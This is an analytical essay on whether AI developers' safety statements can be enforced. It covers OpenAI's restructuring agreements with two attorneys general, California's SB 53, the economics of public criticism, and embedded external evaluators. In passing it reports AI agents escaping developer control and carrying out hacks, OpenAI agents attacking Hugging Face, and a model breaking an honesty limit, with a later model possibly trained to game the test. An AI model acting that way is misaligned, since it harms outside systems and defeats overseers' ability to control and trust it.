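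The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the tax form, defines this mission in law. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025, refers to the mission in that certificate. OpenAI promised to keep this mission after the restructuring and to give its new for-profit business the same one. Three weeks later, Altman signed the tax form, which omitted "safely", but this couldn't change the certificate. To change the mission in the for-profit's own charter, OpenAI would need the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit would have to give California 21 days' notice first.

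The office of Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, nonetheless describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". Ebrahim is concerned that neither company's mission explicitly includes safety.

The missing word "safely" might matter because of one of the agreed terms. On safety and security issues, the for-profit's directors must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests. If they rushed out a risky model because it might speed up medical research, they could argue that this was the best way to benefit all of humanity. An attorney general would find that argument easier to answer if the mission said "safely benefits humanity".

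But OpenAI also accepted conditions that are much easier to enforce than a single adverb:

- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the for-profit's board, but can observe all of its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
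- Senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
- A San Francisco court will settle disputes over the agreement with California.

Suppose the committee ordered OpenAI to hold back a model and the for-profit released it anyway. If an attorney general could rely only on the word "safely", they would have to prove that the model was unsafe. Under the agreement, they would only have to show that the committee had ordered the model held back. The condition is therefore a commitment in the strict sense, unlike the old mission statement.

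The agreement is weaker if the committee never stops a release, which it has the authority but no specific duty to do. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, argues that the attorneys general could still intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. They would have to show that the committee's members had breached their duties to the mission, and they would again be arguing over what the mission means.

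The group also points out that the committee's full powers are apparently set out in an unpublished document from September 2024, so outsiders can't check them. It adds that all but one of the directors sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so the nonprofit's directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two directors would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

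Some of the terms are also as vague as the wording OpenAI deleted. OpenAI promised California that it would "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", and almost any measure would satisfy that.

The attorneys general also have their own interests. The first term in California's agreement is about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the preamble credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic benefit a year. An official who wants to keep those benefits might hesitate to sue. Ebrahim blames both attorneys general for letting OpenAI's board abandon its safety mission. Not For Private Gain is more positive. It still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but calls it a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal because of the conditions.

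The public seems to have lost little legal protection when OpenAI dropped "safely" from its tax form. The certificate of incorporation didn't change, and the agreed conditions gave the attorneys general more grounds to act than the word had. The public lost much more protection in OpenAI's restructuring, because the nonprofit gave up day-to-day control of the business.

#### The pledge to help a rival

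The conditions also affect OpenAI's old pledge to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI. Delaware required the for-profit to use the principles in OpenAI's charter, which contains the pledge, and California required it to publish the charter. Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got".

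Altman's newer principles, published about six months later, leave the pledge out. The omission doesn't release OpenAI from its commitments to the two states. If OpenAI took down the charter or openly disowned it, both attorneys general would have grounds to object.

Enforcing the pledge itself would be much harder. Not For Private Gain notes that the pledge would legally bind the company only if it were in the for-profit's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. A judge would also have to decide whether a particular rival shared OpenAI's values and was close enough to AGI, and it is hard to imagine a court ordering OpenAI to help a rival such as Anthropic.

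#### What a public benefit corporation owes

The new for-profit is a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, so its directors normally have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

Florida values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth at least $17 billion. Few people with that much money in the company would sue to make it more cautious. The foundation might, but it can already remove directors.

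Suing would be easier if the company were listed on a stock market, because stockholders could then sue if they owned either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Campaigners could buy enough to bring a case. Delaware law would still protect directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. A charter that mentioned "safety" would make such a decision a little harder to defend, but the directors could still weigh safety against profit.

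OpenAI's directors have less freedom than this because the states made them put the mission ahead of profit on safety issues. Anthropic's charter commits it to the "responsible development" of AI, but a stockholder who sued over that phrase would probably have to rely on the ordinary balancing rule.

### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued as a donor in 2024 to enforce its founding purpose. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission by building a profit-making business. His claims included breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI had taken money for one purpose and used it for another.

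After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that they found he had known about the restructuring plans by 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

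The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The case therefore doesn't establish whether founding statements are enforceable, including by a donor. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Musk's case against OpenAI shows how a gradual change can defeat a lawsuit. OpenAI moved away from its original structure over several years. If Musk had sued at the first sign of change, OpenAI could have replied that it hadn't yet broken any commitment. By the time the change was obvious, he had missed the deadline to sue. A developer that softens its safety wording one phrase at a time may create the same problem for anyone who relied on the original.

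Even so, the trial gave outsiders evidence they wouldn't otherwise have had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his personal diary to the jury. Two weeks after the verdict, Florida quoted private writings by OpenAI executives in its complaint, including a line from 2017 that they "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". Musk's case over the founding promises failed, but it helped Florida argue that OpenAI never meant them.

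### California's SB 53

Developers can mostly choose whether to make safety claims, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes some safety language compulsory. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and oversee this work internally. They must also review the framework every year and publish reports on new models that include their risk assessment results and whether outside evaluators took part.

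Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. According to an analysis for the legislature, a developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework, even if it says nothing false about it. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty.

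This partly solves the problem of puffery, because the attorney general doesn't have to find a customer who relied on the framework. If a developer writes that it will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test, it can be fined under SB 53, while outside California the broken promise might lead only to embarrassment.

A developer can't quietly withdraw the promise either. If it makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. OpenAI had no such duty when it edited its tax form.

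However, the law covers only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Harm to the teenager in the imagined case falls far outside this definition, so "safe for teenagers" remains a matter for consumer law. The law also did not cover the first hacks by AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake.

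#### Whether the law encourages vagueness

SB 53 lets each developer write the rules it will have to follow. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves the design of safety practices to companies, because they have most of the expertise, and assigns government bodies to check their claims. A developer that promises less has fewer ways to break the law, so developers have an incentive to be vague.

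If a developer wrote in its framework, "We will not release a model that scores above 50% on our biological weapons test," and then released a model that scored 60%, the breach would be plain. If it had instead written, "We will consider appropriate tests before release," the attorney general would have to argue about which tests were appropriate. OpenAI relied on this kind of uncertainty in the dispute over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

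Anthropic's decision to write a separate, thinner framework for SB 53 fits this incentive. The separate framework may protect Anthropic less than it seems to, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. Anthropic could break a promise in its voluntary policy without violating its legal framework, but if it then claimed to have kept the promise, it could violate the ban.

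Some people expect the law to discourage developers from talking about risk as well as from making promises about safety. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the safest response to a ban on misleading statements is to avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. The legislature anticipated part of this problem with late amendments, which, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to what is now $1 million. An executive who gives an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong should therefore be safe.

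Anthropic and OpenAI both said more about the dangers of AI in 2026, after the law took effect. This doesn't suggest that the law silenced them, though they might have said even more without it. The law more plausibly discourages developers from making promises, because a warning about AI gives the attorney general nothing to enforce, while a promise might.

There are also limits to how vague a developer can be. Its framework has to cover every subject the law lists, so it can't leave out cybersecurity or how it assesses risk. Its rivals' frameworks are also public, so an unusually vague one would stand out. Anthropic's example isn't enough to show that the whole industry has become vaguer. The best test would be to compare developers' frameworks from before SB 53 with their current ones, counting the statements specific enough to break.

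AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for advanced AI. In December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced another bill. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes it as an attempt to slow AI development and manage its risks. If lawmakers set limits directly, developers will have less choice about how much to promise. But Congress could weaken the state laws, as the draft bill that Anthropic shared with it would have done.

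## What public pressure can do with safety wording, and how critics should respond

Outside court, people can use a safety statement against a developer without proving that it misled a reasonable consumer. An engineer can quote it in a meeting about a launch date, a school can quote it before renewing a contract, and a journalist can print it next to a leaked email. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for public pressure than for lawsuits. How much these people lose when a developer deletes a statement depends on the kind of statement.

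### One sentence written three ways

Suppose a developer wants to reassure parents about dangerous advice. It could describe its chatbot, express a hope or make a promise.

| Kind of statement | Wording | What outsiders can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Our chatbot refused 98% of requests for dangerous advice in tests with simulated teenagers." | The evidence, and a correction if the figure is wrong |
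| Aspiration | "We want our chatbot to refuse every request from a teenager for dangerous advice." | An account of what the developer is doing about it |
| Promise | "We will publish this test result before every release, and won't release a chatbot that refuses less than 98%." | The result for each new chatbot, and a delay if it falls short |

The description covers only the chatbot the developer tested. If the next one refuses 80% of the requests, the developer can stay silent about it without contradicting itself, but failing to report a result is enough to break the promise.

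An aspiration is harder to break than a promise. In *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, Penttilä counts ideals that a company "cannot yet live up to" among its aspirations, so falling short of one doesn't prove bad faith. Aspirations are probably most useful to employees, who can see the company's decisions and ask how each one fits. Customers and journalists can't see those decisions, so they need a description or a promise.

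When OpenAI dropped the aspiration "safely benefits humanity" from its mission statement, its staff lost a line to quote to their managers, but journalists lost little that they could check. Outsiders who had planned to hold Anthropic to its promise that "we will pause training" lost much more when the company dropped it.

### The case for talk that a company doesn't mean

Some scholars think even insincere talk is worth having. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a gap between a company's words and actions can stimulate improvement. Their subject is corporate social responsibility (CSR), the good a company says it does beyond making money. They see talk as a kind of action, because a company that announces an ideal invites people to ask the company to live up to it.

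Koep (2018) took up this idea in *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication*. Emerald Publishing reports that she interviewed CSR professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US, and found that public statements prompted action inside their companies and made outsiders expect results. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". The interviewees produce CSR statements for a living, so they have a reason to believe the statements work.

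The political theorist Jon Elster (1995), in *Strategic Uses of Argument*, studied how people argue in negotiations and constitutional assemblies. He is known for the phrase "the civilising force of hypocrisy". Someone who speaks in public can't easily say "I want this because it suits me", so even a selfish speaker appeals to a principle. Dropping the principle when it becomes inconvenient would look opportunistic, so the speaker may give something up to stick to it.

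Eriksen (2009) objects that Elster borrows the idea that a better argument has a force of its own, but still explains most behaviour by self-interest. This matters for AI developers because, if only self-interest keeps them consistent, they will stay consistent only while their audience remembers what they said and can do something about it.

A recent dispute at OpenAI fits Elster's account. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Altman vowed to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November OpenAI announced a narrower programme. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers found that it fell far short of Altman's vow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none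 of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation. That is a fair point, but it also explains why the vow was useful. Without an industry standard, critics would otherwise have had to argue from scratch about how much access is enough, but they could point to what Altman had already promised.

Altman's vow was a response to a rival's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts that Altman made it after Anthropic had pledged the same kind of access. If Anthropic had let evaluators in without telling anyone, OpenAI would have had no public pledge to match. Carlos and Lewis warned of this effect in their LSE post, writing that activists who scare companies into silence may stifle the practices they want to spread.

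### How talk can buy trust and time

The opposing view is that a company benefits from a safety promise as soon as it makes one, even if it never keeps it. When The Midas Project (2025) reported that AI companies had fallen short of the promises they made in Seoul, its spokesperson Jimmy Pham said governments and campaigners had to stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them. Customers and recruits who trust a promise may also stop asking for anything stronger.

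*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that when managers use lofty talk to persuade themselves and their staff, it first attracts attention and scrutiny inside the organisation too. If the managers carry on in the same way, the tension between talk and practice leads people to disengage. The article recommends "agonistic" rhetoric, which leaves room for people to dispute what the company says. Like the original argument for aspirational talk, this is a theory rather than a measured result. Both sides seem to agree that a statement does some good only while someone is free to challenge it.

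It is harder to establish whether promises delay regulation. Gallagher argues that lawmakers had to build on the companies' voluntary frameworks to get anything passed. On this account, the promises didn't prevent California's SB 53, but they helped shape a law that leaves the substance of the rules to the companies. Without the frameworks, California might have passed a stricter law or none at all.

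### Whether promises change what AI companies do

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on how closely its public conduct matched them. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple had the lowest, 13%.

These scores can't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have done the same work without signing. To find out, a researcher would have to compare each company's conduct before and after it signed, or compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

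A low score is ambiguous as well, because the study relied on public information. A company that kept its commitments but published nothing about them would look much like one that ignored them. The study found that what companies had done remained "highly uncertain" more than two years later. It attributes this to vague wording and the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the companies, and recommends publicly verifiable commitments tailored to particular companies.

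Individual cases are better evidence of what a precise promise can do. Gallagher reports that xAI published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul six months late. After the coding model broke xAI's new limit on lying, the company released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the same honesty test, just under the 50% limit. xAI may have made this model more honest to comply, or it may have trained the model to do well on that test. Either way, the numerical limit seems to have influenced the company in a way that "we value honesty" probably wouldn't have.

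Google promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the earlier ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch.

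The Midas Project had no legal power over Google. It got two answers by quoting the company's own rule, but it didn't get the evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

These cases suggest that public promises are good at getting companies to publish documents and answer questions. There is less evidence that they get companies to do anything expensive. Some of the best evidence is Karnofsky's belief that Anthropic's old policy pushed it to build better defences. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the one that would have hurt the company most, before it had to act on it.

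### The critics' dilemma

Developers learn not to make promises if critics punish every broken or weakened one, as Karnofsky's regret about his ambitious first policy suggests. But promises become worthless if critics forgive every lapse, because a developer can then gain goodwill from a promise without keeping it.

An example with illustrative numbers shows when critics can avoid both outcomes. Suppose a promise brings a developer a benefit of 8, and staying silent brings nothing. A sincere developer has a 30% chance of having to break or weaken the promise because circumstances change, while a cynical developer is certain to break it.

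| Penalty for going back on a promise | Sincere developer's expected payoff | Cynical developer's payoff | Who promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 3 | Both |
| 15 | 3.5 | −7 | Only the sincere one |
| 40 | −4 | −32 | Neither |

The penalty has to be larger than 8, or the cynical developer gains from its empty promise. It has to be smaller than 8 / 0.3 (about 27), or the sincere developer stays silent. Moderate criticism therefore works better than outrage or indifference.

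In practice, critics can't set the penalty together, because thousands of people decide separately how angry to be, and the angriest usually get the most attention. The range of penalties that would work also shrinks when the future is hard to predict. If a sincere developer had a 90% chance of having to revise its promise, the penalty would have to fall between 8 and about 9. Promises about what a company will do with models several years from now may be nearly that likely to need revision, so critics should probably ask for promises that cover a shorter period.

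#### Criticising silence as hard as hypocrisy

Critics could make it less comfortable for developers to stay silent. If a developer lost 4 by staying silent in the example, any penalty between 12 and 40 would separate the sincere developer from the cynical one. That range is wider than before, so critics would be more likely to set a penalty within it.

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020) observe that people now treat inconsistencies of all sorts as hypocrisy, and that even figures and graphs can provoke the charge. A developer that says little gives critics little to quote and few inconsistencies to find. The MisAnthropic Statement, for example, singled out Anthropic because of how it presents itself.

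Scoring every company against the same list is a partial solution. Apple's score of 13% made it stand out among the White House signatories, even though it had made no boast that critics could show to be false. But such a list covers only companies that signed something. Critics would need a list that includes the others too, and would have to count "no information" as a bad result rather than leave the space blank.

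Critics should point to a specific missing fact that rivals publish, such as a self-harm test result, rather than criticise all silence equally. A developer may have good reason not to disclose how to defeat its protections against biological weapons.

#### Giving credit for open revisions

Critics could also distinguish between developers that explain why they weakened a promise and those that drop it quietly. Suppose the penalty were 10 for an open revision and 40 for a hidden one. The sincere developer would expect to gain 5 by promising, and the cynical one would lose 32 if it tried to hide its revision.

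The weakness is that an explanation is easy to write. A cynical developer could publish a thoughtful post, face a penalty of only 10 and lose 2 overall, which is a much weaker deterrent. Critics therefore need to look at more than tone. A developer deserves more credit if it explains the change before the promise gets in the way of a particular launch, says plainly what outsiders are losing, and offers them something else they can check. Anthropic's rewrite of its pause promise did fairly well by this standard, though it left some deletions unexplained. OpenAI's newer principles did badly, since they omit the pledge to help a careful rival without mentioning the omission.

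Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's evaluator programme is a reasonable model for critics. He welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily with credible partners, but he made clear that it didn't meet Altman's vow. He also criticised OpenAI for citing its commitments to the White House without mentioning the vow. OpenAI could have admitted that the programme fell short and given a date for meeting the vow.

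#### Keeping archives of changed wording

Both responses work only if someone notices the change. Gallagher describes the Midas Project's Watchtower, a public dashboard that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list on a site run by the evaluator METR, links to companies' frameworks and has fields for the dates each was published and last updated.

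Archives mainly deter quiet deletions. In the example, a cynical developer gains 8 from making a promise and loses 15 if it is caught breaking it. If only half of all hidden breaches come to light, its expected loss is 7.5, so it would still make the promise. If an archive exposed every breach, the developer would lose 15 and wouldn't make the promise. Archives don't hurt a sincere developer that announces its revisions, because people would have known about them anyway.

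However, an archive can show that a developer removed a promise without showing whether it stopped the practice too. It also covers policies better than advertisements. And if journalists use it only to count broken promises, the developers that promised most will look worst. Listing developers with no promise on a subject as well would make the archive fairer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

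Someone with access to a developer's internal records could see evidence that isn't in an archive. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

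OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. The terms differ a good deal, as three of the arrangements show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
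| Access | Office space, company laptops and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Non-public information, and all results about models used only internally |
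| What the evaluator can tell the public | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The details of METR's terms come from Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the arrangement. It quotes Anthropic as saying that Anthropic can't veto publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits essential. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

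#### What METR could and couldn't tell the public

METR has already shown how this can work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from using AI to speed up its own research. It also gave METR a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

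The public and private versions of the report differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

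Anthropic's public wording wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the company was. Outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions. And if Anthropic had written only that AI was "helping our researchers", METR would have had no published figure to compare with 1.97.

The public still had to take much of METR's work on trust. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which is broader than the narrow categories it described in October.

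Redactions don't always matter so much. METR ran an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

#### Whether access can replace a promise

Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough to hold a company accountable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure of ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

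METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public counts against the idea that its role is just for show, but its authority is still limited. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could do little except complain. Ending it would be embarrassing mainly because Amodei publicly pledged "ongoing, employee-like access". Since the access depends on a promise, it can't completely replace promises.

Evaluators also need a standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Gallagher makes a similar point about Anthropic's thin legal framework, which is so easy to follow that an auditor would probably find the company compliant.

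An evaluator can find a danger and warn people about it even if the developer has made no safety promises. It can also distinguish a developer that has only stopped talking about safety from one that has cut its safety work. But it can't tell employees, customers or campaigners what they were entitled to expect unless the developer or a regulator has stated it publicly.

This matters more because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models behaved dangerously, Transluce could report it in full to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release, but the public might hear nothing. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public transparency and oversight.
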